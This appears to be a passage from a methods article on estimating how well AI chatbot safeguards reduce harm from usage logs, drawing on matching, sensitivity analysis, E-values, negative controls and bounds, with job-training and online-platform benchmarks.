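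A conversation can also be too small a unit. The May 2026 update to ChatGPT introduced what OpenAI calls safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that the model can use in a user's later conversations. If an analyst compares conversations with and without some other safeguard, a note from a protected conversation may make the same user's later unprotected conversation safer. Assigning the safeguard by user avoids this, unless people have several accounts.

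Interference can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 accounts have a filter and 1,000 do not, and each group would receive 10 harmful replies if no account had the filter. The filter blocks all 10 in the first group, but users successfully repeat six of the blocked requests on accounts in the second. The log then shows no harmful replies in the first group and 16 in the second, an apparent reduction of 16 per 1,000 accounts, although the filter only reduced the total from 20 to 16.

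### A framework for the effects of conversations

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) sets out which effects a study can estimate when the user and the AI shape the conversation together. Its main example is a randomised comparison of a civil and an uncivil chatbot. A therapist and an internet troll may both get the uncivil one, but the therapist calms the conversation while the troll escalates it. Random assignment shows the effect of being given that chatbot, which differs from the effect of having an uncivil conversation.

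The table applies four of their effects to a safeguard.

| Effect of | Question for the developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What happens when an account gets teen mode? | The mode may not change every conversation as intended |
| Policy | What happens under one set of rules for replies rather than another? | Updates or memory can change the rules during the study |
| One message | Would a different reply at this point have reduced harm? | Few conversations have the same history |
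| A feature, such as tone | Does a gentler tone itself reduce harm? | Other features change along with the tone |

For a single message, the framework holds the history of the conversation fixed. If $H_t$ is everything said before the reply at turn $t$, the effect of reply $a$ rather than $a'$ is

$$E[Y(H_t,a)-Y(H_t,a')].$$

Estimating this from logs requires the reply to be as good as random among conversations with the same history. Fresh and Shin explain that this is unlikely because a user's unrecorded traits affect both the outcome and what the user writes, which in turn affects the reply. Long conversations are also nearly unique, so there may be no others with the same history to compare them with.

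The framework doesn't remove these obstacles, and it mainly concerns studies in which researchers control the chatbot. It is still useful because a developer who follows it has to specify the question before choosing the unit. For teen mode, I think the best question is usually how assignment to it affects users. Answering that question doesn't require judging which reply in a conversation caused the harm, although with logs it still requires unconfoundedness.

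### Harm that moves elsewhere

Users can also take harmful behaviour to a service whose logs the developer can't see. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied Reddit's 2015 ban on certain communities. In Ofcom's summary of the results, some members left Reddit, and those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80%. Hate speech in the communities that the remaining members moved to did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the ban did not simply move the problem to other parts of Reddit, but the 80% figure excludes the people who left.

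The unit in which harm is counted can greatly change the measured reduction. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 members each post 10 hateful comments a month. After a ban, half of them move to another site and continue at the same rate, while the rest stay and cut their hateful comments to two a month. Hate speech falls by 80% among those who stay, by 90% on the original site, and by 40% across both sites, from 10,000 comments a month to 6,000.

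Moving elsewhere may still reduce harm if the new site has a smaller audience. Ofcom cites a study of far-right channels that moved from YouTube to BitChute, where their hate speech and disinformation reached fewer people. That benefit is less relevant to a private conversation with a chatbot. If a teenager leaves ChatGPT for a less careful chatbot, ChatGPT's logs show one fewer user at risk, even though the teenager may be in more danger.

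A developer can at least compare how many users leave with the safeguard on and off. If more leave with it on, the developer can recalculate the effect assuming that those who left still experience harm elsewhere at their previous rate. If the safeguard still appears to reduce harm, displacement at that rate does not explain the result. Ruling out a higher rate would require information from outside the logs, such as a survey of users who left.

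## How adjusted estimates compare with experiments, and how to state the remaining doubt

Researchers have checked adjusted estimates against experiments for job training, online advertising and software features, but apparently not for an AI safeguard. They take an intervention whose effect an experiment has already measured, estimate the same effect from non-randomised data, and compare the two estimates.

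### The job-training data

In the 1970s an American programme, the National Supported Work demonstration, offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects and assigned places at random. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used its data to test the adjustment methods of the day, keeping the trainees but replacing their randomised control group with people from two national surveys.

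Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reproduce LaLonde's results. The experimental estimate was that training raised men's annual earnings by $886. In 1975 the trainees had earned about $3,000, and the survey respondents about $14,000 or $19,000, depending on the survey. A raw comparison with the full surveys therefore made training appear to lower annual earnings by $8,870 or $15,578. Regressions on all of LaLonde's covariates gave estimates from −$1,228 to +$1,466, depending on which respondents he used. Tests of model fit did not show which estimate to believe.

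Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much closer in 1999. They kept only the men with recorded earnings for 1974, which left 185 trainees, and used the propensity score to discard survey respondents unlike any trainee. The experimental estimate for this smaller sample was a gain of $1,794, and their estimates were close to it.

Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd questioned that success in 2005. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) recounts that they repeated the analysis on three versions of the sample and measured the bias directly. One way to do this is to compare matched survey respondents with the men whom the experiment had denied training. Neither group had the training, so any gap is bias. Smith and Todd preferred to combine matching with difference-in-differences, which removes gaps that stay constant over time,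 such as those between local labour markets.

Abadie and Imbens tried their own estimator on the 185 trainees and 2,490 survey respondents. With one match per trainee, simple matching gave a gain of $2,090 and the bias-corrected version gave $2,450, which was further from the experiment's $1,800. The correction helped when they used more matches. With 16 or more, the simple matching estimate fell outside the experiment's 95% interval of $490 to $3,100. The corrected estimate stayed inside it for every number of matches they tried.

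An interval that wide makes the test fairly easy to pass. *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (2017) adds that the gap between matching estimates and the experiment is much smaller than the worst bias the matching could have had. The close agreement may therefore be partly due to luck.

Abadie and Imbens also simulated 10,000 datasets resembling this one, with a true gain of $2,000.

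| Method | Average bias | Root-mean-square error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching, 1 match | −$490 | $870 | 93% |
| Bias-corrected, 1 match | +$40 | $740 | 96% |
| Simple matching, 4 matches | −$850 | $1,030 | 72% |
| Bias-corrected, 4 matches | +$50 | $600 | 94% |
| Simple matching, 16 matches | −$1,800 | $1,890 | 7% |
| Bias-corrected, 16 matches | +$170 | $620 | 90% |
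| Linear regression | −$2,040 | $2,280 | 44% |
| Regression with squares and interactions | +$2,700 | $3,020 | 40% |

This is good evidence that the correction works when the groups differ greatly on the recorded covariates. It doesn't test how the correction performs when they differ on unrecorded ones, because the simulated earnings depended only on covariates the analyst could see.

Imbens and Yiqing Xu returned to the real data and compared ten estimators. With one of the two surveys, bias-corrected matching came closest to the experiment's $1,794. With the other, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. After they trimmed that second sample to improve overlap, the methods agreed better with one another, but every estimate was negative, while the experiment's figure for the same kind of men was +$306. The standard errors were too large to rule out chance. In LaLonde's original male sample,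 modern methods also agreed fairly well and mostly gave negative estimates, although the true effect was positive.

Segment effects were harder to recover than averages. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect for men with each trainee's characteristics, using both the experimental data and the survey that had given the better results. The estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the survey data. In the survey estimates, more than a quarter of the trainees appeared to lose from the training, even though the average was nearly right. Trimming narrowed the range but did not remove the problem.

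### Tests on digital platforms

The job-training studies compare people from different surveys, which may measure earnings differently. Platform studies avoid this problem because the same log records everyone, and they are much larger.

In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues used 15 Facebook advertising experiments. They set aside the randomised control group and compared users who saw an advert with users who were eligible to see it but did not. In half of the studies, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever matching or regression method they used.

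The follow-up, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), had far more data, with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 user features. It used deep-learning models to predict who would see the advert and who would respond. The table shows the median increase due to advertising.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
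| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjustment usually helped. Double machine learning removed at least half of the raw bias in more than half of the cases, but in about a fifth it did worse than no adjustment. Neither study tested bias-corrected matching. It probably would not have corrected the estimates, because it relies on the same covariates.

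Adjustment worked much better in a third Facebook study. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) examines how much more likely people are to share a link after a friend has shared it. Facebook had randomly hidden some friends' posts, which provided an experimental estimate for comparison. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with users who had not come across the link through a friend, and adjusted for different sets of covariates.

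| Adjusted for | Times as likely to share after seeing a friend's post |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | about 22 |
| General account features, including age and gender | 20.0 |
| General features and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 |
| General features and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 |
| All of the above | 7.4 |
| Experiment | 6.8 |

Adjusting for one well-chosen covariate, past sharing from the same website, removed more bias than adjusting for thousands of less specific ones. Adjusting for all of them together gave an estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. However, adjustment removed little bias for websites that few people had shared from before, because the record of past sharing from those sites was almost empty.

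The most recent test is also the most similar to evaluating a safeguard. In December 2022 Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, compared the two groups on two measures of performance. They recovered the experimental effect on a general measure, provided they tuned the machine-learning models on held-out data. Without tuning, doubly robust estimates could be as biased as the raw difference.

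For the problem the feature targeted, even the best methods estimated a fall of 54%, whereas the experiment found 43%. The bias appeared in every subgroup. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in effect, because the volunteers had turned the feature on before the two weeks of measurement and the randomised users had only just received it. But the covariates explained almost none of the variation in the targeted outcome, so unmeasured differences between the groups are a likely cause.

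### What carries over to safeguards

The choice of estimator explains only a small part of these differences. *Close Enough?* attributes its poor results more to the data than to the models. An auction decides who sees each advert, using bids and predictions that change from moment to moment, and Facebook did not keep a record of each auction. The 5,000 features described the users well but left out much of what determined who saw the adverts.

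A developer is in the same position if a live risk score triggers a safeguard but the log keeps only a monthly summary of that score, not its value at the time.

The link-sharing study suggests recording past behaviour that closely resembles the outcome. When the harm is too rare for past instances to be useful, the analyst needs a more common related behaviour, such as how often self-harm came up in an account's chats before teen mode took effect. Even a good record of past use may not show why users opt in, whether to a Windows feature or to a stricter chatbot filter.

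Eckles and Bakshy's figures also show how an error that is tolerable in one setting can reverse the conclusion in another. Their unadjusted estimate of the effect, as a difference in percentage points, was only 13% too high, because the friend's post caused most of the sharing. But their unadjusted estimate of the rate of sharing without that post was about a quarter of the true rate. Suppose a safeguard halves harm from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000, and an analyst makes the same proportional error about harm without it. The analyst would estimate that rate at 0.24 per 1,000 and conclude that the safeguard had doubled harm.

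### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

When there is no experiment to compare with, an analyst can at least calculate how large a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to change the conclusion. Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis does this for matched pairs. Let $e_i$ and $e_j$ be the true probabilities that the two accounts in a pair have the safeguard on, given everything that matters, including what the log omits. The analysis supposes that their odds differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

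$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e_i/(1-e_i)}{e_j/(1-e_j)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

With $\Gamma=1$ there is no hidden difference. Two accounts that look identical in the log could still differ if $\Gamma=2$, with one having twice the other's odds of receiving the safeguard.

Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, harm occurred in exactly one of the two accounts, and that in 70 of these pairs it was the off-account. (Pairs with harm in both accounts or neither don't affect this test.) If the safeguard did nothing, the chance that the harm was in the off-account would be at most $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$ for each pair. The analyst then calculates how likely 70 or more such pairs out of 100 would be.

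| $\Gamma$ | Highest chance that the harmed account is the off-account | Largest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.025 |
| 1.6 | 62% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.28 |

The result holds up to a $\Gamma$ of about 1.6. Beyond that, it could have arisen even if the safeguard had no effect, provided that accounts more prone to harm were less likely to have it on. More data would raise this limit, but never above 70/30, or about 2.3.

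The calculation is pessimistic because it allows the hidden factor to predict almost perfectly which account in a pair comes to harm. It also requires that no account appear in more than one pair. Bias-corrected matching reuses accounts, so the analyst has to match again, one to one and without reuse, to apply this version of the test.

The direction of the hidden difference matters as much as its size. If the group with the safeguard on is riskier in ways that the log misses, that bias would hide some of the safeguard's benefit, so it can't explain an estimated reduction in harm. But if cautious users chose the safeguard themselves, their caution could explain some or all of the reduction.

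### E-values

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, needs only the estimated risk ratio. This is the harm rate with the safeguard on divided by the rate with it off, after adjustment. For a ratio below 1, the analyst first inverts it, so a halved risk becomes $R=2$. Then

$$E = R+\sqrt{R(R-1)} = 2+\sqrt{2}\approx 3.4.$$

To explain away a halved risk completely, a hidden factor would have to be related to both the safeguard and harm by risk ratios of at least 3.4 each, over and above the measured covariates. For example, it might be 3.4 times as common in the off-group and multiply the risk of harm by 3.4. A weaker link on one side needs a stronger one on the other. With ratios $a$ and $b$, the most that the hidden factor can distort the estimated risk ratio is a factor of

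$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

If $a$ is 5, a $b$ of about 2.7 is enough to turn no effect into an apparent halving.

The analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If the risk ratio's interval has an upper limit of 0.8, $R=1.25$ and the E-value is only 1.8, so a fairly weak hidden factor could make the interval include no effect.

Safeguards can easily involve hidden factors as strong as a value of 3.4 requires. In the earlier example of staff reacting to incidents, the missing reports were four times as common in the on-group and were associated with four times the harm, which hid a real benefit. A factor of the same strength that favoured the on-group could make a useless safeguard appear to cut harm by more than half.

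Ruling out zero effect may also be the wrong test. Young and Dillon's estimate for the targeted outcome easily passed a standard sensitivity test, because no plausible hidden factor could have accounted for all of so large an effect, but the estimate was still quite inaccurate. When the size of an effect matters, they recommend testing it against other values, such as the cost of the treatment. Suppose a safeguard is worth its side effects only if it cuts harm by at least a quarter, which means a risk ratio of 0.75 or lower. A hidden factor with ratios of about 2.4 could distort the estimate by a factor of 1.5, enough to turn a true risk ratio of 0.75 into an estimate of 0.5.

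### Whether the thresholds are arbitrary

Critics object that nobody knows whether an E-value of 1.6 or 3.4 is large. A halved risk always has an E-value of 3.4, however many covariates the analyst matched on and whether the safeguard was switched on at random or by a worried reviewer. Readers can therefore call the same threshold high or low depending on whether they want to believe the result.

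Analysts usually respond by comparing the threshold with measured covariates. They leave out each important covariate in turn, repeat the matching, and record how strongly that covariate relates to the safeguard and to harm. If the strongest one, say late-night use, has ratios of 2 for both, a hidden factor that met a threshold of 3.4 would be much stronger than any covariate in the log. Someone who knows the product can then dispute whether such a factor is plausible.

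The experiments show that this reply can fail. Young and Dillon calibrated their test against their strongest measured covariate, and the biased estimate passed. In the study of 15 Facebook experiments, Gordon and colleagues simulated the missing covariate needed to bring each estimate into line with its experiment. In some cases it had to explain more than all the measured covariates combined. An analyst without the experiment would probably have dismissed such a strong covariate as implausible.

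Calibration works only if the measured covariates predict harm well. If they explain almost nothing, an unmeasured confounder could easily be stronger than the best of them. A developer should therefore report how well the covariates predict harm on held-out cases alongside any sensitivity threshold.

### Outcomes the safeguard cannot affect

A negative control can reveal hidden bias, whereas a sensitivity analysis only calculates how large that bias would have to be to explain the result. The analyst repeats the matched comparison with an outcome that the safeguard cannot have changed, so any apparent effect must come from something else.

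For a filter on replies, a suitable outcome is whether the user's first message in a conversation was risky, as long as the filter was not active in that user's earlier conversations. Suppose 30 per 1,000 first messages are risky among matched on-cases, compared with 24 per 1,000 among their matches. The filter had not yet acted, so the on-cases were already riskier in a way that the matching did not correct. The analyst must leave this outcome and any near-duplicate out of the covariates for the test, or the matching will hide the gap.

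LaLonde ran such a test with earnings from 1975, before the training began. Imbens and Xu repeated it with modern methods, and every estimate from the survey data showed a large negative "effect" on those earlier earnings, even in the sample where bias-corrected matching had come close to the truth. Without the experiment, the test would have been a good reason to distrust an estimate that happened to be about right. Imbens and Xu also show a study of lottery winners that passes the test. It had six years of earlier earnings, and the groups' earnings histories matched after adjustment.

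A failed test does not prove that the main estimate is biased. Imbens and Xu had to drop 1975 earnings from the covariates to run their test, and the main analysis, which includes those earnings, may still be sound. A pass is also weak evidence if the control outcome has different causes from the harm, or is so rare that the test would miss a real difference. If only 1 in 1,000 earlier conversations contained a confirmed dangerous reply, a comparison of a few thousand matched cases would pass almost any such test.

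Another version compares two off-groups. Some accounts may lack teen mode because the rollout had not reached them, and others because of a fault in the settings. Neither group had the mode, so their harm rates should be equal after matching. If the rates differ, at least one group is a poor stand-in for the on-group.

Subtracting the gap in the negative control from the main estimate is valid only if the hidden difference shifts both outcomes by the same amount, which is the parallel trends assumption in another form.

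### Bounds that do without unconfoundedness

The economist Charles Manski instead dropped the assumption of unconfoundedness and derived the bounds that the data still place on the effect. Abadie and Imbens list such bounds and sensitivity analysis as alternatives when unconfoundedness is implausible.

Suppose harm is coded as 0 or 1 and occurs in 2 of every 1,000 on-cases. Without the safeguard, the rate in the same cases could have been anything from 0 to 1. The effect on the on-group therefore satisfies

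$$0.002-1\;\le\;\tau_{\text{on}}\;\le\;0.002-0,$$

so it lies between −0.998 and +0.002. At one extreme the safeguard prevented harm in 998 of every 1,000 cases, and at the other it caused every harm that occurred. The bounds always include zero, and their width is always 1, however large the log.

The bounds can exclude some serious possibilities when the outcome is common, but when harm is rare they leave open every plausible reduction. The upper end is still slightly useful, because it rules out the safeguard having added more than 2 harms per 1,000 on-cases.

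Assumptions weaker than unconfoundedness can narrow the range of possible effects. Suppose the on-cases have 2 harms per 1,000 and their matched off-cases have 4, and the developer is confident that, without the safeguard, the on-cases would have been at least as risky as their matches. The on-cases' rate without the safeguard would then have been at least 4 per 1,000, so the safeguard prevented at least 2 harms per 1,000. If the developer also accepts that the on-cases would have been at most five times as risky as their matches, their rate would have been at most 20 per 1,000, and the effect lies between −18 and −2 per 1,000.

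That range is wide but excludes zero, and each end depends on a stated assumption. The first assumption is reasonable when staff or a classifier turned the safeguard on because a case looked dangerous, but not when the safeguard is a filter that careful users choose to turn on.
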